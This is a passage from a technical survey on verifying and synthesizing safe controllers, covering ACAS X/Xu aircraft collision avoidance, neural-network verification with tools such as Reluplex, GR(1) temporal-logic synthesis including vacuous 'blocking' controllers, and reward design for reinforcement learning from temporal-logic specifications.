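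All three would produce additional alerts because the safe regions are cautious. When two aircraft approach at the same height, the optimised table delays any alert until it is clear which way the intruder is drifting. In the example above, with a three-second pilot delay, a provably safe system would have to alert at 14,100 ft at the latest, even though most such encounters would resolve themselves. A false alarm in the 2015 comparison took up some of an engineer's time, but one in the cockpit would distract the pilot, which the designers of ACAS X had set out to avoid. The follow-up advisories proposed by Cleaveland and colleagues would help, since they let the system remain silent for as long as it can still recover.

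Of the three options, the run-time check has the strongest evidence for its guarantees. Building the regions into the optimisation would complement it, because a table that already avoids unsafe advisories would seldom need correcting. It is unclear whether the developers adopted any of the three. Six years later, Cleaveland and colleagues still describe a system that selects advisories by averaging table scores and applying heuristics.

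### ACAS X in 2026

The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, has had an FAA equipment standard since February 2020, and the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation from September 2023, that nobody had yet applied for certification under the new standard. European rules did not allow ACAS Xa at the time, although a change was being prepared.

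A 2026 commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS X as having arrived in US airspace, but early that year no US rule required it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that existing ones be retrofitted.

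Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress advisories close to the ground. The NTSB also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue them at lower altitudes. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), a February bill, would give the FAA 180 days after enactment to complete such a study. The NTSB recommended a separate version, ACAS Xr, for helicopters, but the technical standard for ACAS Xr had not yet been published at the time.

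## Neural networks trained to imitate a collision avoidance table (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, can advise an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. Its table of turn advisories comes from the same kind of optimisation as the table for large aircraft and takes up more than 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the table as too large for the avionics of the time. Developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that these networks need less than 3 MB. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

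For each state, a network returns a score for every advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Training brings these scores close to the table's and is designed to give the same advisory the lowest score. It uses no safety specification, so this is a simple example of train-then-verify. Jeannin and colleagues had checked the table for large aircraft entry by entry, but researchers couldn't check the networks this way, because a network has no entries and returns an advisory for every combination of real-valued inputs.

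The system's inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height. To speed up computation, the developers replaced an initial single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of that time. Each network passes the other five inputs through six layers of 50 ReLU units and returns a score for each of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

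### Checking a single decision

A one-step query consists of a region of inputs and a forbidden output. For example, the region might contain every state in which the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the forbidden output might be "clear of conflict". The verifier either finds an input in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that there is none.

A network with two ReLU units shows how this works. Its input is x and its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Bound propagation passes intervals through the network and finds that each unit returns a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the intervals don't record that the two units are never on together. Splitting solves this by checking the cases separately.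 If the first unit is on, the second is off and y = x, and if the first is off, y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

Splitting on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would create too many cases to check, so verifiers use bounds to find units that stay on or off throughout the input region and split only on the rest. Katz and colleagues avoided further splits by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Their program, Reluplex, treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function.

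Suppose Reluplex has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the small network returns at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5, which requires the first unit to return 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and x with it. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without a split. Reluplex splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

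Reluplex was a large advance in 2017. It solved all eight simple queries about two of the networks, each within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of them within four hours each.

Katz and colleagues then tested ten more demanding properties. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested. The proofs took about eight hours in total for one property and three and a half for the other. A property about distant, slow intruders took more than four and a half days and remained undecided on 4 of 45 networks. Another query, about strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height, ran out of time.

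Two properties failed. Under the first, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. These turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the property had been too strict. The second failure was a real error. After a weak left turn, when the aircraft were far apart in height, the network should have either continued the turn or ended the alert, but for some inputs it did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

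These networks and properties have since become a standard benchmark. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which gives tighter bounds than intervals, and then split either the input region or individual units. According to Teuber and colleagues, some verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny neighbourhoods around given inputs. For properties that cover the whole input space, Teuber and colleagues put the state of the art in 2024 at a few hundred ReLUs.

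### Why one-step checks do not rule out collisions

A network could alternate every second between a strong left and a strong right turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead. It would never advise "clear of conflict", so it would have the property that Reluplex proved on 42 networks. But the aircraft would never turn more than three degrees from its original course and would fly almost straight at the intruder. To rule this out, a verifier has to model how the aircraft move and how each advisory changes the next input. For ACAS Xu, it also has to follow the switches between 45 networks.

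In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof under very favourable assumptions: sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A near collision means less than 500 ft of horizontal distance at the same height. The two aircraft start every encounter more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range.

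They changed the controller slightly, by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, and the verifier can simply run it on each of them instead of analysing its ReLUs. The search starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets by position, heading, speeds and last advisory. The coarsest grid gives 1,267,200 sets.
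2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier if the last advisory was, say, "strong left".
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks really do advise "strong left".
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, in which case the collision can't happen, or until the aircraft are out of range, in which case the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

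Synthesis computes a losing set backwards in a similar way, but it has to consider every available action, whereas this search follows only the actions the networks select.

It usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters using the original networks, without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional advisory, "do not turn". The networks' list of advisories comes from the table, so imitating the table more faithfully would not add the missing one.

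In another, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. A third collision seems to come from how the input represents angles. As the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, the input jumps although the situation has hardly changed, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision.

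Random simulation rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number that developers had used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were approaching each other in height, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained no collisions. All the collisions in the simulations involved aircraft slower than 453 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

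The search also proved, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system has no collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Few drones reach those speeds, which are close to the speed of sound. The proof does not cover the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at up to 2,400 ft/s can enter and leave a circle 1,000 ft wide between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

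### Bounding the probability of a collision

A verdict of "unsafe" doesn't distinguish a controller that fails often from one that fails once in a billion flights. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead computed an upper bound on the probability of a near collision. They used nine smaller networks, each with 125 ReLUs, that give climb and descend advisories loosely modelled on ACAS X. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.)

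Their method divides the input space into cells and asks a one-step verifier which advisories are possible in each cell. If all of a cell gets the same advisory, it can stay large. Otherwise the program splits it, so that small cells gather along the boundaries between advisories. It then computes the probability of a near collision from each cell c:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ_i p_i · max over c′ in C_i of P(c′)

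A(c) is the set of possible advisories, p_i is the probability of the i-th random outcome, and C_i contains every cell that this outcome could lead to. Both maxima take the worst case, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability in this model.

The true probability can be much lower than the bound. In a simplified test, the first bound was 1.0, which is uninformative. Splitting the cells where outcomes differed most lowered it to 0.37 and finally to 0.027, while the number of cells grew from 340,000 to 12 million. For the full problem, the program ran for about ten days on nine processor cores and proved that the probability is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds out.

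For an aviation system, 6% is a weak guarantee. Some of that 6% reflects a pessimistic model in which the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. In the cases that Katz and colleagues plotted, the bound for the networks was only slightly higher than an estimate for the original table under the same assumptions, so most of the risk seems to come from the modelled pilots and intruders rather than from compressing the table into networks. Early on, the analysis also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

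### Turning unlimited safety into a one-step property (VerSAILLE)

The two-part proof that Teuber and colleagues used for cruise control, called VerSAILLE, also works for collision avoidance. The braking rule is an example of a control envelope, which permits certain actions in each state and leaves the choice among them open. The first part of the proof establishes an invariant, a set of states that contains every permitted start and no collisions, and that no permitted action can leave. The second part checks a statement about the network N:

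for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action N(x) in x.

If this holds, the system can never leave the invariant. With Reluplex, engineers had to choose properties that seemed sensible, and nobody had shown that those properties were enough to prevent a collision.

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues used the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved in 2015. These regions have curved boundaries, which standard network verifiers can't process. The tool NCubeV (also written N3V) replaces the curves with straight pieces, sends the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier, and tests each suspected counterexample against the exact formula. Because the formula combines many conditions with "and" and "or", simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but a better way of grouping them reduced this to about 19,000.

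The tests covered eight networks that give climb and descend advisories, each with 270 ReLUs and each used after a different previous advisory, with the intruder in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed, and the tool took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list every region with a counterexample, from 5,259 regions for the best network to 49,428 for the worst. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb and the network then tells the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

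Two networks passing the check doesn't make the whole system safe. As soon as one of them issues a different advisory, another network takes over, and six of the others are unsafe. The check also leaves out "clear of conflict", and even the two networks that passed had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending. However, some of the failures may overstate the danger because, as in the comparison with the table, the safe regions don't allow for later corrections.

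### When the computer rounds

These proofs about envelopes all treat the network's output as an exact real number, but computers round. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that a tiny error can invalidate a proof. Its example is a robot at distance p from a wall that can only stand still or move forwards. If the robot chooses a new speed v at least every T seconds, the rule vT ≤ p keeps it from hitting the wall. But at p = 0 the only safe speed is exactly zero, and any rounding error that makes the speed positive causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because small forward errors accumulate. The rule becomes robust to these errors if the robot can also reverse.

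The 2024 envelope for cruise control had a similar flaw, since it relied on braking at exactly full force in the tightest situations. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised it and proved the new version robust. They model the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then adds an error of limited size. A robust envelope always contains an action that is safe whatever error the opponent picks. The network has to choose such an action in every relevant state.

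The two collision avoidance networks that had passed in 2024 also passed this stricter check, in 27 and 19 minutes. A program then generated an implementation of each network for a chip with limited precision. The proof set how much error the hardware could add, and the program chose the number of bits for each variable to keep the total error within that limit. Generating each implementation took under two hours.

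### What closed-loop verification can handle

Most available tools still check single decisions. In Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey, only three entries in the comparison of methods for trained controllers concern whole trajectories, and two of them give probabilistic guarantees. Methods that compute reachable sets forwards in time add some over-approximation at every step, so they become less precise as the time horizon grows.

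An invariant avoids this problem because checking one step is enough. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use one without a ready-made envelope. They divide a proposed invariant into regions. For each region, a network verifier computes a set containing every action the network might take there, and a second solver checks, without using the network, that all the actions in this set keep the plant inside the invariant. If the check fails, the program splits the region and tries again, unless it can show that the invariant is wrong. This method took seconds for a network with two layers of 1,024 units, while checking the network and plant together timed out after an hour for networks with more than two layers of 56 units. Someone still has to propose the invariant, which may be the hardest part for a complicated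 plant.

| Study | Networks | Scope of the guarantee | Time horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | 45 with 300 ReLUs each | Rounded inputs, own speed 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Unlimited | 32 minutes, 128 virtual processors |
| Katz and colleagues | 9 with 125 ReLUs each | Probability bound, four continuous inputs | 40 seconds | About 10 days, 9 cores |
| Teuber and colleagues | 2 with 270 ReLUs each | Intruder in level flight | Unlimited | 17 and 21 minutes |
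| Teuber, Lohar and Beckert | The same 2 | Level flight, with bounded output errors | Unlimited | 19 and 27 minutes |
| Zhou and Tripakis | Up to 2 layers of 1,024 units | Plants that move in discrete steps, with a given invariant | Unlimited | Seconds |

The times are hard to compare because the guarantees differ so much, but the choice of method clearly matters. An earlier analysis of a simpler horizontal system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours on their machine. But the earlier method could also allow for pilot delay and inaccurate sensors.

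All the aircraft studies have only a few continuous state variables. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells or grid points, so a method that divides up the state space won't work for a controller that receives camera images. Katz and colleagues state this limitation of their own method.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

A network that fails in some regions may still be useful in others. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid design that uses the networks only where engineers have verified them and the original table elsewhere. Before installation, a verifier would check the input space box by box, testing whether every advisory the network could give in a box is acceptable throughout that box. The aircraft would carry the networks, the parts of the table for the boxes that failed, and a simple conventional program to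 choose between them.

The memory saved depends on how many boxes fail. If 5% of a 2 GB table had to stay, the system would need about 100 MB, far more than the networks alone. The failures probably cluster along the boundaries between advisories, where a small error in a score changes the advisory.

Results from a much simpler game suggest that the remaining part could be small even for a poor network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network to evade an intruder that actively tries to hit it. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which only 185,000 were critical, meaning that the right action still avoids a collision but a wrong one may not. The network passed in only 21,400 of the critical cubes, and more than 90% of the others contained a real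 counterexample. Yet the failed cubes make up only 0.7% of the state space. Only 9.9% of random flights reached a critical cube, which may also explain why the network learned so little about these cubes in training.

The safety of the hybrid design depends on what "verified" means. If it means that the network agrees with the table, the system repeats every mistake in the table, and the 2015 comparison found billions of questionable entries in the version for large aircraft. If it means that the advisory lies in a proved safe region, the table may fail the same test in the boxes where it is supposed to take over.

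A network may also be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. Such a graph can reproduce a table exactly, so engineers would not have to verify an imitation, but they would still have to check whether the table's own advice prevents collisions.

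## Robot controllers generated directly from temporal logic

Researchers checked the ACAS X table and the ACAS Xu networks against a precise safety specification only after both had been built. Synthesis starts from the specification instead. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) used synthesis in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* to generate controllers for mobile robots that react to what they sense.

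In the paper's first example, a robot searches a workspace of 12 regions for someone called Nemo. It must keep looking in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds Nemo, it must stay there and turn its camera on. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. No fixed route can do this, because the right behaviour depends on where Nemo turns up.

### Assumptions and guarantees

No robot can guarantee to patrol a building if somebody may lock the doors for ever. The specification therefore has the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the robot keeps its guarantees". Each side has three parts:

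- conditions on the starting state
- rules for every step, of the form "always B"
- goals of the form "always eventually B", which means that B comes true again and again for ever

In the Nemo example, one assumption is that the Nemo sensor can change only while the robot is in region 1, 3, 5 or 8. One of the robot's rules is that from region 1 it can only stay or move to region 9. One of its four goals is "always eventually, the robot is in region 1 or sees Nemo".

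Specifications of this kind belong to a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time, but for GR(1) the algorithm that Kress-Gazit and colleagues use takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. GR(1) can't express some requirements. For example, it can't require the robot to settle somewhere for good while leaving it to choose when. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that they could still express most of the tasks they came across.

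The algorithm treats the specification as a game. In each turn, the environment sets the sensor values, and then the robot chooses its next region and actions. The robot wins if it meets its goals for ever, or if the environment fails to meet its own.

### A corridor solved by hand

A corridor has three cells in a row: left, middle and right. A forklift lane crosses the middle cell, and a lamp is on while the lane is in use. In each turn the lamp switches or stays as it is, and the robot then sees it and moves by at most one cell. The specification is:

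- Assumption: always eventually, the lamp is off.
- Rule: always, if the lamp is on, the robot is not in the middle cell.
- Goals: always eventually left, and always eventually right.

The rule leaves five states: the left and right cells with the lamp on or off, and the middle cell with the lamp off. The algorithm works backwards from the right cell to find the states from which the robot can be guaranteed to reach it.

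1. In the right cell, the robot has already arrived.
2. In the middle cell, it can step right whatever the lamp does. In the left cell with the lamp on, it can wait, and step into the middle when the lamp goes off. The assumption rules out waiting for ever.
3. In the left cell with the lamp off, the lamp may stay off, and the robot steps into the middle. Or it may come on, and the robot is in the waiting state from round 2.

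A fourth round adds no states, so the calculation has reached a fixed point. All five states are winning for the right cell and, by symmetry, for the left. The algorithm must also make sure that the robot can continue from each goal to the next. It would remove any dead-end goal states and repeat the calculation, but the corridor has none.

For one assumption and one goal, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the set of winning states as

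νZ. μY. νX. (G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬A ∩ Pre(X))

G contains the goal states, and A contains the states the environment has to keep visiting, which here are those with the lamp off. Pre(S) contains every state from which the robot can make sure the next state is in S. μ means that the calculation starts with the empty set and adds states, and ν means that it starts with all states and removes some. The three terms stand for being at the goal and able to continue, getting one round closer, and waiting while the assumption is unmet.

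The same calculation gives the strategy. Each state's rank is the round in which it entered the set, and the robot moves to a state of lower rank or, if it can't, to one of equal rank. On its way to the right cell, it therefore waits on the left while the lamp is on, enters the middle when the lamp is off, and then steps right, where it switches its target to the left cell. With five states and two targets, the controller is a table of ten entries.

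A real robot moves continuously, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues add a low-level controller for each move in the table. Each controller drives the robot from any point in one region into the next without entering a third.

### When no controller can exist

Without the assumption about the lamp, the calculation stops at the right and middle cells. The environment can keep the lamp on forever, so no controller can get the robot across from the left, and the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealisable. The specification is also unrealisable if the robot must choose its move before seeing the lamp, because the lamp could come on just as the robot enters the middle cell, so it could never enter safely.

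Checking a single controller can't show that the requirements are impossible to meet. A counterexample rules out only that controller, so engineers might keep improving it when the fault lies in the requirements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote conflicting requirements in a larger example, in which a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points across 35 regions. One rule required the robot to start herding any dog it sensed, unless it was already herding a cat. Another required it to herd a cat unless it was already herding a mouse, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, the robot can't obey all three. The algorithm produced no controller until they added an exception for dogs to the rule about cats.

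"Unrealisable" applies to the model, however, and cells that are too coarse can hide a controller that would work on the real plant.

A positive answer also depends on the model's assumptions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors and a fully known map. If the robot senses Nemo in region 9, which the assumptions rule out, the controller has no defined response and execution stops. The same can happen if somebody picks up the robot and moves it. Stopping is usually acceptable for a search robot but isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

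### The cost of a discrete model

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of sensors and actions. The herding robot has 35 regions, three yes-or-no sensors and three actions, which allows at most 2,240 combinations. Ten more sensors would multiply this by 1,024. In 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues could generate a controller with 50,000 states in about an hour on a desktop computer.

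For a robot that can move in any direction, dividing the floor into regions is enough. A car has momentum and a turning circle, so its model needs a grid over speed and angle as well as position. Abstraction-based synthesis builds such a model in advance. For every grid cell and action, it records all the cells the system could occupy one time step later. To find a controller that reaches a target and avoids obstacles, the algorithm starts with the set of cells inside the target. It then repeatedly adds every obstacle-free cell that has an action whose possible next cells are all already in the set, until there are no more to add.

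Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, measured the memory this takes for car models with two to five state variables, ranging from position alone to position, heading, speed and turn rate. The controllers in the last two columns come from larger grids than the transition tables do.

| State variables | Transition table | Compressed | Controller table | Compressed |
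|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 MB | 0.5 MB | 275 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 3 | 135 MB | 0.5 MB | 465 MB | 1.1 MB |
| 4 | 5.6 GB | 0.5 MB | 2.2 GB | 1.4 MB |
| 5 | 364 GB | 0.5 MB | 47 GB | 1.5 MB |

The largest transition table did not fit in the machine's 100 GB of memory, and a 47 GB controller is far too big for the small processors that run most control software.

Majumdar and colleagues compressed the table of successors by training neural networks to predict the successors of each cell. They measured the largest error over all pairs of cell and action, then enlarged every prediction by that error. The enlarged predictions are guaranteed to include every successor in the original table, but they also include false ones, which can make the algorithm miss some winning states. A second type of network adds far fewer false successors but needs 33 MB for the largest car.

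To compress the controller, Majumdar and colleagues trained another network to choose one of the permitted actions in each cell. They then ran it on every cell and stored the correct actions for the cells where it chose wrongly, which made up 0.45% of the cells for the largest car. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes the same combination of network and table for aircraft, but here the table comes from a specification, so a controller that agrees with it is safe in the model. However, Majumdar and colleagues built the model from sampled trajectories and can guarantee it only with a certain confidence. The computation is also slow, taking 50 hours to compress the transition table for the largest car and another five for the synthesis.

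More memory would not make a generated controller efficient or comfortable. The corridor robot could wait a thousand turns at each end and still satisfy "always eventually". Following the ranks avoids such delays, but only as a by-product. Kress-Gazit and colleagues choose the route with the fewest moves between regions, so crossing a large hall counts the same as crossing a small room. Designers who want a deadline can add a counter to the state, but a counter with ten values can make the model ten times larger. Energy use and comfort are even harder to handle because a GR(1) formula contains only yes-or-no conditions, so designers would have to turn these quantities into thresholds.

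### Winning by blocking the other robot

A gap in the specification can have worse effects than delay. If the specification has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the robot does its task", it is true whenever the first part is false, so a robot can satisfy it by making the environment break the assumptions.

A 2019 paper by Majumdar and colleagues illustrates this with a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so robots can change rows only in the middle. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. A second robot could block the middle forever, so the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. A sensible controller waits for the second robot to pass and then crosses. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that waits until the second robot has moved to the upper row,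 then drives the controlled robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The controlled robot never visits its goals again, but it also prevents the second robot from reaching the lower left corner. This makes the assumption false, so the controller is formally correct.

The waiting term of the fixed-point formula allows this because it accepts any state in which the robot can keep the assumption unmet, whether the environment fails on its own or the robot prevents it from succeeding.

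Majumdar and colleagues therefore also require non-conflictingness, which means that after any finite stretch of the game, the environment must still be able to meet its assumptions. Their algorithm accepts a waiting state only if the game can also move on from there towards the goal. This takes a fourth nested fixed point, but the worst-case number of steps still grows only with the square of the number of states.

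In all five test mazes where blocking was possible, the standard algorithm produced a controller that blocked the second robot. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to compute a blocking controller with 64 states. The new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced a controller with 5,799 states that lets both robots do their work. When the researchers changed the rules so that blocking was impossible, the controllers were much closer in size, at 3,926 and 6,000 states.

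Non-conflictingness ensures only that the environment has some way to succeed, and the real environment may be unable to use it. If the second robot had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going to the upper right, the new controller could still block it. Cooperative synthesis, another remedy, first looks for a controller that enforces the assumptions and the guarantees together, and weakens this requirement if none exists.

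*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a toy forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved again, because its controller could force the environment to violate an assumption in its specification. The developers had their tool label every transition with the reason for including it. They then traced the behaviour through the 80-state controller and changed the specification.

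Model checking the original formula would not have found the blocking robot, because the robot satisfies it. The missing requirement concerns what the environment could still do, but LTL describes only what happens in individual runs. Branching-time logics can describe the different ways a run might continue, so a model checker for such a logic can test a finished controller for non-conflictingness.

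### Checking a controller after generating it

A generated controller is specific to its plant model, so when a robot receives new map data, the standard method has to solve the whole game again. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead computes a controller from the specification alone. It attaches a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to each possible output. Given a particular plant, a program tests which conditions hold and builds an ordinary controller from the permitted outputs. The method covers safety specifications such as "never collide", but not goals such as "keep visiting both ends".

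A later example is a scheduler that assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. If each task keeps a processor busy for exactly one step, standard synthesis would typically return a controller that alternates between the two. That controller fails when tasks take longer. The universal controller instead permits assigning a task to the first processor in exactly those plants where doing so causes no overload and leaves a safe way to continue.

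These exact conditions take a lot of computation to find and are hard to read. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) therefore learn simpler ones from a few example plants. For each output, an algorithm solves the game on the examples, sorts the situations into those where the output is right and those where it is wrong, and looks for a short branching-time formula that separates them. For the scheduler, it finds the condition "the first processor is not busy".

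That formula is correct for the example but not for every plant. Finkbeiner and colleagues tried it on a plant that reports "busy" only once a processor is already overloaded. The learned conditions held, but the assembled controller caused overloads. Their method therefore ends by model checking the assembled controller against the original specification on the new plant. If the check fails, the algorithm learns new conditions from that plant. The new formula for the scheduler no longer relies on the busy signal. It uses the plant model to check one step ahead and permits only assignments that can't cause an overload.

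A proof for an exact synthesis algorithm covers every controller the algorithm can produce, so checking the result again mainly guards against software bugs. If any step relies on learning, the proof no longer covers the output. The compressed car controllers needed a test on every cell for the same reason. On a finite plant, such a check takes little computation compared with synthesis.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested their method on a robot that had to avoid obstacles on a square grid. They learned the conditions from a single 2 × 2 grid, and on larger grids the method was more than ten times faster than both standard synthesis and the exact universal method. When a new plant fails the check, the algorithm still has to solve the full game for it, so the time saved depends on how closely new plants resemble the examples.

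## Reinforcement learning rewarded for meeting a temporal logic specification

Exact synthesis needs a complete model of the plant. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, or the plant itself, on which to try actions. Researchers have combined the two by turning a temporal logic formula into a reward. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

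1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it.
2. Run the automaton alongside the plant, so that the learner sees the state of both.
3. Give a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state.
4. Apply a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Training rewards the controller for satisfying the temporal logic formula, but it does not produce a proof that the finished controller will do so, and a high reward does not always mean that the formula is satisfied.

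### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a robot has to visit regions A and B again and again for ever and never enter region C. The robot's position alone doesn't determine the right action. Halfway between A and B, it should head for B if it has just been to A, and for A if it has just been to B. The automaton supplies this memory with four states:

- "A next" changes to "B next" when the robot reaches A.
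- "B next" changes to "round complete" when the robot reaches B.
- "Round complete" is the accepting state. One step later it changes back to "A next", or straight to "B next" if the robot is already in A.
- "Failed" follows from any other state as soon as the robot enters C, and the automaton never leaves it.

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton visits "round complete" infinitely often. An automaton with this acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton. If the robot has 100 possible positions, the learner must handle 400 combinations of position and automaton state. The training program doesn't have to list them in advance, because it updates the automaton after every step using only the region the robot is in.

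Each visit to "round complete" earns a reward of 1. Most algorithms also multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, because otherwise the total could be infinite. If a round takes n steps and the robot gets through it without entering C with probability s, the expected total is

sγ^n / (1 − sγ^n)

Suppose the robot can choose between a short route, which takes 20 steps per round and has a 1% risk of slipping into C each round, and a safe route, which takes 30 steps per round. On the short route it will eventually enter C, so the probability of satisfying the formula is zero, compared with one on the safe route. With γ = 0.99, however, the short route scores 4.3 and the safe route 2.8, so a perfect learner picks the short route even though it is certain to fail.

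A γ above about 0.999 would reverse the order. But if the risk were 0.01% per round, γ would have to exceed 0.99999. Alur and colleagues report that a large enough discount factor exists for each plant, but that how large it must be depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. In practice, people choose a large default value and hope that it is enough. Alur and colleagues also prove that no reward and discount factor fixed in advance will work for all transition probabilities, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach b".

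Other methods reward a run by its margin, which is how far it stays from violating the specification. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a controller that succeeds by a large margin on most runs and violates the specification on the rest can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. For example, a margin of 10 on 90% of runs and 0 on the others averages 9, while a margin of 5 on every run averages 5.

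### Why no learner can promise a good controller

Improving the reward or the algorithm can't close the gap completely. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when a learner can give the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee of learning theory. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a controller whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

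Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved a limit on learning from specifications in linear temporal logic. They considered algorithms that, with high probability, learn a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that can be bounded without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Such an algorithm exists only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "stay in A for the first 100 steps". "Eventually reach A" doesn't qualify, because a robot that hasn't reached A yet may still do so. Neither does "never enter C", because a robot that has stayed out of C so far may still enter it.

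Their proof uses a very small decision process, which we can fit to the patrol robot by renaming the states. The robot starts in a room with two buttons. Each press of the correct button opens a door to a loop through A and B with probability p, and each press of the wrong one drops the robot into C with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. A controller that always presses the correct button satisfies the formula with probability one, but the robot doesn't know which button is correct.

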